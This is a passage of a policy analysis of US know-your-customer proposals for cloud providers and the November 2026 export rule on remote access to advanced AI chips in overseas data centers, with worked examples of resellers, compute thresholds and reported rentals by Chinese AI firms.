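- names, addresses and the places from which they would use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
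- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

The supplier would then have had to verify the identity, through documents or other methods, before opening the account. Its program would have had to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners, and suppliers to recheck the information periodically.

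The proposal attached a deadline to most of these duties.

| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Each year | Provider certifies its own program and every foreign reseller's | Within a year of the last certification |
| Department asks for a foreign reseller's written program | Provider hands it over | 10 days |
| Provider makes a covered transaction (one that could lead to the training of a covered model), or learns of one | Provider reports to the department | 15 days |
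| Foreign reseller makes a covered transaction, or learns of one | Reseller reports to the provider | 15 days |
| The same transaction | Provider passes the reseller's report to the department | 30 days after the transaction |
| Provider knows that a foreign reseller has not fixed faults in its program | Provider ends the relationship | 30 days |
| Customer closes an account or last uses it | Supplier keeps the identity records | At least two years |

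A provider that broke the rules could have faced a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. Providers that ran an approved program against abuse of their services could have obtained an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

The yearly certificate would have included a list of the provider's foreign resellers, the number of customers, and the number of foreign customers whose identity nobody had verified, with a date for closing each of those accounts. Resellers would have kept their own customers' names, and the department would routinely have seen them only in a training report. An investigator who wanted any other name would have had to ask for it, possibly from a company in another country. The department seems to have foreseen this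 problem, since it would have considered whether the United States had a legal assistance treaty with a country when deciding whether to restrict accounts from there.

### Its status in December 2026

The department has not finalized the proposal. The law firm Akin expected a final rule when it summarized the public comments in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, but AGORA's archive still lists the text as proposed.

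The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the legal basis for the training reports, but Executive Order 13984, which supports the identity checks, is still in place. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice that the president signed in March 2026, extended the emergency on which that order depends for another year and listed the order among the measures taken under it. The department could therefore probably still finalize the identity checks, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports.

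Congress has considered two replacements, and neither would restore the whole scheme. A draft by Representative Josh Gottheimer dated January 11, 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to pass the verification to the intelligence agencies when the user had links to certain foreign entities. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write the rules. The draft has no provisions on resellers or beneficial owners, so the department would have had to decide how far down a chain of suppliers the checks reached.

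By June, Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar had settled on a milder bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The House referred it to its Judiciary Committee on June 30. According to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), current law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, so a company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. However, in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. The bill's official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications" to the government,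 which fits Gottheimer's description better.

The Cloud Security Act may not advance soon. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three measures on AI chips to the annual defense bill. The act is not one of them. American law therefore still has no general requirement that cloud providers identify their resellers' customers, although the November 2026 export rule leads suppliers to ask about Chinese and other restricted users of data centers abroad.

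### One provider, one reseller, three end users

Suppose an American cloud company leases 4,000 H100 chips to a foreign reseller for 90 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $26 million. The reseller leases 200 of the chips to a drug company, 600 to a university laboratory and 3,200 to a consulting firm. The consulting firm signs on behalf of a startup, whose engineers use the chips to train a language model.

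| End user | Chips | Chip-hours | FLOP at 35% utilization | Provider's record | Reseller's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | 200 | 432,000 | 5.4 × 10^23 | Reseller's name and payment; hours on a 200-chip block | Drug company's name, owners, payment |
| University laboratory | 600 | 1.3 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | Reseller's name and payment; hours on a 600-chip block | University's name, payment |
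| Startup | 3,200 | 6.9 million | 8.6 × 10^24 | Reseller's name and payment; hours on a 3,200-chip block | Consulting firm's name, owners, payment |

The startup's name appears only in the consulting firm's files. The provider has the most accurate record of how much compute was used, but only if its own software assigns the chips. If the reseller divides the cluster itself, the provider's log may show only a total of 8.6 million chip-hours, though its network data might still reveal that 3,200 of the chips were exchanging data as one group.

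An analyst with only the provider's log could wrongly conclude that the reseller crossed the European Union's threshold, because the total comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The reseller trained nothing, and the analyst could miss the startup that did train a model, since it isn't in the log. The startup's run falls just under the threshold at 35% utilization and crosses it at about 41%, so a regulator would want to ask the startup for its job logs, but would first need to know that the startup exists.

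Under the January 2024 proposal, the reseller would have verified the drug company, the university and the consulting firm. The consulting firm would probably also have counted as a foreign reseller, because it obtained an account to supply computing to someone else, so it should have verified the startup. If the model met the department's criteria, the firm's report would have included the startup's name and owners, the estimated number of operations and the expected training dates. The proposal would therefore have closed the gap in this example, but only if the consulting firm realized that the rule covered it.

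### Customers who count as American

The proposal's largest gap for counting compute is its exemption for accounts whose customer and beneficial owners are all US persons. If the three end users, the reseller, the consulting firm and their owners had all been American, each supplier would only have had to establish that its customer was American. The proposal would have required no identity records or training reports for these accounts, however much compute the startup used. The thresholds in the California and New York laws apply regardless of nationality, so the proposal's records would not have helped enforce them against an American developer.

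The term "US person" also includes any company organized under American law and anyone located in the United States, whatever their citizenship. A foreign company's American subsidiary is therefore a US person, and the proposed rule would have covered its account only if it had a foreign beneficial owner. But a beneficial owner had to be an individual. If the parent company has thousands of shareholders and none holds 25%, whether the subsidiary has a foreign beneficial owner depends on who has "substantial control", which the proposal did not define. A supplier can reduce this problem by also recording the customer's ultimate parent company and where it has its headquarters, both of which US chip export controls take into account.

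The exemption for US persons also conflicts with the requirement to report training. The proposal covered training "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, so a foreign company that trains through an American intermediary should have appeared in a report. But the proposal also exempted accounts opened for use by verified US persons from all of these rules. The department could have argued that an account used on a foreign company's behalf did not qualify, while suppliers could have concluded that it did. A final rule would need to settle this.

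The exemption exists because Executive Order 13984 rests on a statute that gives the president emergency powers over foreign threats. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centers and cloud providers, doubted that this statute allowed the department to regulate dealings entirely among Americans. A rule covering domestic customers would probably need an act of Congress.

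The exemption matters less for American resellers. Their American supplier would have had no duty to supervise their checks, but they counted as providers themselves, so the department could have inspected and fined them directly. With a foreign reseller, the department's main option would have been to make the American supplier end the contract.

### What a supplier knows

A supplier had to report a training run only if it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the term covers both actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, and that investigators can infer this awareness when a supplier deliberately ignores the facts. A supplier could not have avoided the duty by refusing to read its own usage logs.

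That standard works reasonably well for a supplier that deals directly with the developer and negotiates the size of the cluster, but badly for one that sees only a reseller. In the example, the American provider can tell that someone used 3,200 chips together for 90 days. The duty to report depended on whether the model could help with cyberattacks, which the provider can't tell. The consulting firm might know what the model is for. The reseller in the middle has neither the detailed usage data nor a direct relationship with the developer, so it could honestly say it had no knowledge.

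The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called the reporting standard unworkable and asked that providers be allowed to rely on their customers' own certifications about their models. A certification gives investigators a statement they can later compare with the usage log, and a false one may expose the customer to penalties. But it also gives the supplier a reason to stop asking questions. A better rule would presume knowledge once a single user has more than a set number of chips, unless the supplier has checked and recorded an explanation. The November export rule takes a similar approach to foreign data centers. According to WilmerHale, a hardware exporter is now presumed to know of a violation if the data center will not or cannot supply enough information to show that it complies.

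### Each further layer

An American provider had to ensure that "any foreign reseller" of its services kept an identification program. The definition of a foreign reseller seems to cover a reseller's reseller, such as the consulting firm, but the provider has no contract with that firm and may never have heard of it. The provider's yearly list of foreign resellers could include only the ones it knew about.

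Errors also accumulate along a chain of suppliers. If each supplier correctly identifies its own customer 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a chain of three correctly identifies the end user about 86% of the time. The rate is probably lower for customers with something to hide, because they tend to end up with whichever supplier checks least. Banks have the same difficulty with shell companies, and Egan and Heim expected it to persist in cloud computing.

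The deadlines could also conflict. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report after learning of a covered transaction, but the provider had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If the consulting firm did not learn what the startup was training until day 40, its report would have been due by day 55, after the provider's deadline on day 30. The department could have fixed this by counting the provider's 30 days from when it received the reseller's report.

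A provider can use its contracts to forbid a reseller's customers from reselling without permission. Alternatively, it can require every reseller to pass on the same disclosure duties to anyone it sells to, and reserve the right to inspect the records. Legitimate resellers would accept the second option more easily, since consulting firms often buy capacity for clients. But a provider that earns $26 million from a reseller may not inspect the records very carefully.

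### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. It objected on grounds of cost, privacy, competition and effectiveness.

The coalition compared the department's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 for each review with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. These figures probably measure different things, since a bank checking a company for money laundering does much more than match a name with a document, and most cloud customers would need only the lighter check. Still, the gap is so large that even a figure well below the banks' would have been a serious expense for some providers. A hosting company with 100,000 customers to check would pay $3.9 million at the department's estimate and $50 million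 at the banks' lowest figure. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with financial crime rules.

Checks on large AI customers cost very little by comparison. In the example, reviewing all three of the reseller's customers would cost $13,500 at the banks' highest figure, about 0.05% of the contract. Whether a rule requiring these checks is affordable therefore depends almost entirely on how many customers it covers.

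The coalition's privacy objection is harder to answer. To identify its foreign customers with any confidence, a provider must collect information from everyone, including Americans. The proposal's text supports the coalition's reading, because it required suppliers to exercise "reasonable due diligence" on any customer who claimed to be a US person. The coalition also argued that the definition of IaaS was so vague that it might cover blogging platforms and virtual private networks, and that the department should not "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet." The proposal required suppliers to protect the records and limit access to them, but thousands of hosting companies holding copies of identity documents would still be an obvious target for thieves.

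Several groups warned that foreign customers would leave. According to Akin, some commenters told the department that honest AI developers would have an incentive to move to non-American providers. The coalition expected ordinary users to leave too. Egan and Heim accept that American rules on their own could push customers toward places with lighter regulation, so they want the United States to agree on common standards with Europe, Japan and other partners. The risk is greatest for ordinary web hosting, which a customer can buy almost anywhere. A developer who needs thousands of the newest chips on one network has fewer alternatives, though newer cloud companies outside the United States are adding more.

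The critics were most confident that the checks would not work. The coalition quoted a 2023 report by the president's telecommunications advisory committee that concluded the checks in Executive Order 13984 were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated that finding and urged the government to revise or rescind the order. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, doubted that the scheme would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-backed hackers who had used valid accounts to stay undetected. It also feared that the scheme would divert money and staff from real security work.

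These are good arguments about hacking, because a hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon, can get it with a stolen account, and can replace it the next day. A large training run occupies thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months, so a supplier has time to check who is using them and notice if something doesn't make sense. None of the critics' evidence concerned customers doing large training runs, and the government had little evidence on them either.

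In its fairly brief defense, the department noted that other industries already have similar requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Banking is the main precedent. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. A customer identification rule for cloud companies would presumably also need a few visible penalties before resellers took it seriously.

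### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme avoids most of the industry's objections by checking far fewer customers. Providers would verify a customer only when its compute approached a threshold set at about the level used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. This would affect only a handful of customers and the best-equipped providers, including Microsoft, which had already called for customer checks of this kind.

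| | January 2024 proposal | Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | All foreign customers of IaaS, of any size | Customers near or above a high compute threshold, American or foreign |
| Timing | Before the account opens | Before the customer reaches the threshold |
| Information | Identity, 25% owners, payment, contact details, internet addresses | Identity, 25% owners, directors, board members, purpose of the computing |
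| What providers report | Foreign training of models that could help with cyberattacks | Customers that match government "high-risk" profiles |
| Resellers | Foreign resellers keep their own programs, which the provider certifies yearly | Provider investigates sublessors "where relevant" |

The high-risk profiles would include companies on US sanctions and export control lists, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, customers whose funding is unclear, and requests for much more compute than the leading models need. The provider would not have to look at the customer's code or data. Companies already give most of the required information to their banks, so honest customers should have little trouble supplying it.

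Because the scheme includes American customers, it would produce records that regulators could use for the state laws as well as export controls. Its weakness, the opposite of the proposal's, is that it leaves out every customer below the threshold, including someone training a small but dangerous biological model. Egan and Heim say governments would need other safeguards for those customers.

In the example, the provider's meter adds all 4,000 chips to the reseller's account. If the threshold were 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the reseller would reach the first warning level, 50% of the threshold, about two days before the 90-day lease ended, which is much too late to be useful. Egan and Heim expect providers to know sooner, because contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve the sales team, as this $26 million contract would. But the sales team would be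 negotiating with the reseller and would learn about the startup only if it asked.

Applying the threshold to a reseller's total usage becomes less informative as the reseller grows. A reseller with hundreds of small customers could pass the threshold every few weeks without any of them training a notable model, and staff would soon learn to ignore the false alarms. Applying the threshold to each end user is more accurate, but the provider can't do that without the reseller's records. Egan and Heim briefly mention sublessors but don't settle whether the threshold applies to the reseller's total or to each end user's.

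As a workable compromise, a provider could use its partner agreement to require each reseller to name any end user who receives more than 512 chips at once, the same limit suggested earlier for accounts funded by credits. The reseller would also record the user's ultimate parent and anyone acting for it, and the disclosure duty would pass down to any further reseller. In the example, the reseller would name the university and the startup but keep the drug company's details to itself. Because the reseller would not share its whole customer list, it should be less afraid that the provider will poach its business.

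The two schemes can also work together. Egan and Heim suggested light identity checks on all IaaS customers under Executive Order 13984, with full investigations only for customers near the threshold. The industry objects mainly to the light checks, because they would reach millions of ordinary accounts. A government interested only in large training runs could reasonably skip them and begin with the investigations. These would involve so few customers that the government could also test the results. Egan and Heim propose spot checks by a government team and financial rewards for employees who report violations. An inspector could ask a reseller for the file on its largest customer, call the company named in it, and ask what it was using 3,200 chips for.

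## Checking remote access through overseas data centers

Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, but for several years they have been able to rent them in data centers outside China, sometimes through an intermediary. A supplier that wants to prevent this has to identify the end customer, as with any reseller. It needs to know where the customer or its parent company is headquartered and how many chips the customer can use, but not whether the customer's model has passed 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Since November 19, 2026, a BIS rule has required a US license for many of these rentals.

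### Companies reported to have rented chips abroad

One of the earliest known cases is iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on a US trade blacklist. According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, iFlytek used cloud companies and rented access through third parties to reach Nvidia's A100 chips. CSIS also mentions an accusation that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used intermediaries to buy banned components. That would be a more obvious violation, because the controls clearly covered purchases.

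Most of the recent reports concern Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. Moonshot rents the computing it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to an unnamed person quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He said this broke US export rules. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) states the accusation as fact in its headline, but the remarks it quotes include no evidence and don't specify the number of chips. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

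Kratsios's post combined two claims with different legal consequences. Moonshot needed a license if it acquired the servers, but if it only used servers that someone else owned in Thailand, whether it needed one depended on a question about renting that BIS did not address directly until four months later.

Two other reports about Moonshot describe deals it had not completed. The Information reported in November that the company had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, through a data center in Indonesia. The Reuters report gives neither the number of chips nor the length of the lease. At Silicon Data's August price of $5.50 an hour for a Blackwell B200, $150 million would buy about 27 million chip-hours, or about 3,100 chips rented for a year. At 35% utilization, those chips would perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

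Moonshot also held talks with at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more AI chips, according to a CNBC report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for running finished models, but it also asked about training capacity. Training on 8,000 B200s at 35% utilization would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 in about six months.

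Nvidia B300 chips reportedly turned up in a data center used by the state-owned phone company China Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions this in one sentence and gives no location for the data center, so the chips may have been smuggled into China rather than rented abroad.

Trade figures suggest that the business was larger than these cases. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a light-hearted but detailed legal commentary, notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the US tightened its controls on China. It attributes this to companies building data centers there to sell computing to China. That is plausible, but import figures don't show who used the chips, and American cloud companies also have data centers in the region.

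### Whether the rentals were legal

Many of these rentals looked legal when companies arranged them. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) tightened the controls on advanced chips by requiring a license to send them anywhere in the world "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others.

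The word "for" in the 2023 rule was ambiguous because the rule did not expressly state whether it covered renting out a chip's computing power. If a Malaysian company bought chips and rented them to a Chinese developer, the Malaysian company was the buyer, owner and operator, so an exporter could reasonably conclude that the chips were for that company. But if the company bought them only because the developer had agreed to rent them all, they were arguably for the developer.

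BIS's next steps made renting look safer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with allowances that varied by country. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In guidance that month, BIS told exporters to look closely at sales to data centers above 10 megawatts. It also warned that they might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. An exporter could reasonably infer that renting to an ordinary commercial customer was still allowed.

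A year later BIS took a stricter line on sales. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, it stated that subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a license to receive advanced chips even outside China, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to November 2023. But according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

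In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS read the 2023 wording more broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as stating that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips sent to restricted companies. Under this reading, a chip was also "for" a Chinese company if that company was the real purchaser, even indirectly, or if it remotely used more than half of a data center's computing capacity. BIS advises anyone who violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

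Under this reading, some exporters had been breaking the law for three years under a test that BIS had not published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". BIS has a reasonable case when a Chinese company arranged the purchase and an intermediary only signed for it, because the chips were for that company in the ordinary sense. Its case is much weaker against a data center operator that bought chips for the general market and later found that one Chinese customer was using 55% of them. The quoted 2023 wording contains no percentage, and BIS's earlier advice supported the opposite reading.

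Nvidia had started using a similar test shortly before the rule appeared. In November it told data center operators to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Another article from the same outlet describes the condition as requiring 51% of an operator's "business" to come from non-Chinese companies. These measures can differ, because an operator could sell a third of its chip-hours to Chinese customers but get half its revenue from them.

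A percentage limit also lets large data centers rent far more capacity to Chinese companies than small ones can. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition, though that is about 65 times the capacity that triggers the new rule. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to a Chinese company would be under the new rule's threshold but would break Nvidia's condition. As BIS reads the 2023 control, that operator might also have needed a license.

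### How the rule works

The November rule applies to the hardware and the companies that sell or hold it. It covers remote access by controlling what those companies may use the hardware for. Suppose a data center in Germany buys 2,000 H100 chips and rents 1,200 to a carmaker and 800 to a software company registered in Ireland.

The seller of the chips to the data center needs a license if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies from restricted countries. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The software company's 800 chips therefore come to about 12.7 million, just over the threshold. If the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters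 in Shenzhen, the sale needs a license.

The control continues after the sale. If the software company had replaced a French tenant a year later, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer of the chips within Germany, even though nobody had moved them, and the operator would need a license. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware. Companies that ship chips without a license must tell the buyer in writing that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorization. Installing the chips in foreign-made servers doesn't remove the requirement.

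#### Adding up linked data centers

Capacity counts toward the threshold whether it is in one data center or spread across "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. If the software company had 400 chips in Germany and 400 at a Dutch site that the operator ran as part of the same pool, the total would still be 800. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad argues in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that two sites aren't linked merely because one corporate group owns both. Operators therefore need a record of how their networks connect their sites, as well as a list of the chips at each one.

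Lawyers disagree more about the customers than about the sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) and AnJie Broad both find it unclear whether an operator must add up the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. Three unrelated Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would have 4.7 million TPP apiece, well under the threshold, but 14.2 million together. The plural in "to or for companies" slightly favors adding them up. Until BIS clarifies this, an operator would be wise to track both the individual and combined totals.

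#### Customers who act for someone else

The rule also covers some customers that aren't from a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble includes a customer that trains models for a company from a restricted country, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The sale to the software company could therefore need a license if its 800 chips were training a model for a client in Beijing, even if Irish investors owned the whole company.

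This part of the rule addresses the reseller problem more directly than the unfinished January 2024 proposal on cloud customers, which treated whoever signed the contract as the customer. But because it also covers companies that provide models, it extends far beyond training. A European AI company might rent 5,000 chips and sell access to its chatbot to thousands of businesses, including a Chinese airline. The data center would then have to decide how much of that capacity was "for" the airline. Counting all 5,000 chips would be absurd, but counting only the airline's share would require usage records that the data center doesn't have.

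#### Ownership and unanswered questions

A seller is expected to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. According to National Law Review, the preamble's stated purpose is to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. Holland & Knight considers this an expansive reading of "ultimate parent" because it covers control as well as ownership. AnJie Broad notes that having Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders does not by itself bring a company under the rule. But a test based on headquarters does cover subsidiaries of widely held Chinese companies, which the January 2024 proposal could have missed because it looked for individual owners.

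If the data center refuses to answer or can't, the seller must treat that as a red flag. Unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead, BIS will presume that it knew about the restricted use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that a supplier can't treat a lack of customer information as evidence that no license is required. In the German example, the server maker could not ship if the data center replied only that its tenant was "an Irish company" and declined to name the parent. A signed statement from the tenant may not be enough either. In AnJie Broad's view, the supplier needs an explanation it can check.

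This changes the incentives in a chain of suppliers, because missing information can now stop a sale, at least of new hardware. A data center that already has all the chips it needs is under less pressure.

#### Existing services and the exception for recommender systems

A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing to companies from restricted countries can continue only if it has a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS confirmed the deadline in guidance on December 1 and said it would review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule does not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export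 restrictions", which would hurt operators much more if they need to buy more American chips.

The rule makes an exception for computing used only by a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online store uses to suggest products. Anything that generates text, images, code or other new content doesn't qualify. The supplier must send BIS a report, which according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. Katten also points out that the documents conflict, because the preamble says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a license.

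The exception will be hard to police because recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips. An operator using it will depend heavily on what the customer says, although investigators can at least check the statement in the report to BIS.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware, since BIS had not done so.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
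|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

At $3 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $20 million a year, which many medium-sized companies could afford. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the TPP of 758 H100s. The new threshold is also far below the 10-megawatt mark in the May 2025 guidance. Ten megawatts would power around 7,000 H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

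A threshold in TPP avoids one difficulty of converting chip-hours into FLOP, which is that a chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it processes. TPP multiplies speed by that length, so it is roughly the same in any format, and an operator can add up its chips' TPP without knowing how a customer uses them.

The threshold of 758 H100s is very low compared with those for training. That many chips have a combined peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They would take about 440 days at 35% utilization, or more than eight months at 60%, to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws would take about 12 years at 35% utilization. The cluster threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110, 10^20 FLOP/s, was about 133 times higher than the combined peak of 758 H100s.

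This makes sense if the aim is to limit how much advanced computing Chinese companies have for any purpose. Running finished models also takes computing, and a developer can do a great deal of useful research on 758 chips. At 35% utilization, those chips would take less than five days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the figure in the European Commission's test for a general-purpose model. The threshold would produce far too many cases to be a good way of finding only the largest training runs.

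### What the rule does not count

The threshold applies to the capacity a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the lease lasts. A Chinese company renting 10,000 H100s for ten days would be far above it, but at 35% utilization could do only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company renting 700 H100s for two years would stay below it, but at the same utilization could do 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold if all of it went into one model. Both results are consistent with the rule's purpose, which is to control access, but they mean that a regulator can't use a list of BIS licenses as a list of large training runs.

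The new records will still be somewhat useful for counting compute. Katten advises data centers to track the total compute allocated to each customer group across linked sites. An operator that does this will know the number of chips and the ultimate parent behind each large account. It would then need only the hours used to roughly estimate each company's operations. The rule doesn't require operators to make this estimate or to combine their figures with those of other operators.

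BIS will also receive some regular hardware reports. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports list deliveries, which would help an inspector check that an operator's list of chips is complete, but they don't show who uses the chips.

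The rule's text does not cover computing rented from an American facility, according to National Law Review, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore need a licensed supplier to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chips in Virginia. American providers may still choose to refuse such customers, and other controls, such as sanctions, may apply. The unfinished January 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify these customers.

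### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the act supports every part of the rule, because the rule appears to regulate a service that companies outside the United States provide. The firm also notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it such powers, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the law.

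The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to items that its export rules cover, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it on January 12, 2026. The Senate has its own version, but the act had not become law when WilmerHale wrote in mid-November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

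The act would confirm the November rule and also address the gap for American data centers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, it is meant to clarify that certain kinds of foreign remote access to computing hosted in the United States fall under export controls. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects it to extend controls beyond hardware makers to cloud providers, data center operators and other platforms that offer remote computing.

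BIS can defend parts of the rule without the act. Making a license for new chips depend on how the buyer will use them is an established method of export control, and a seller about to ship servers is clearly exporting something. The rule is harder to defend for chips that have been in a foreign data center for years, where the only "transfer" is a change of tenant. The 90-day requirement looks the hardest to defend. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licenses for existing services would lift.

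A foreign operator with no American business might ignore the requirement until a court rules on it. Most can't take that risk, because they need Nvidia's next generation of chips. Suppliers also have reason to be cautious, because they face penalties under the older and less disputed controls. The legal uncertainty may therefore affect daily practice less than it would for a purely domestic rule.

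### Effects so far

The rule has been in force for little more than two weeks, and most of the evidence about its effects comes from unnamed people describing what they expect. The person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027, and computing available in China could not make up the shortfall. Another source said that Moonshot was looking harder for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The rule would still apply in Europe, because it covers data centers anywhere outside the United States.

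Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), another Chinese developer, has not released its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned for November. A source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation from their models. Reuters' sources said Moonshot's development has slowed for the same reason. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any delay is due to the rule.

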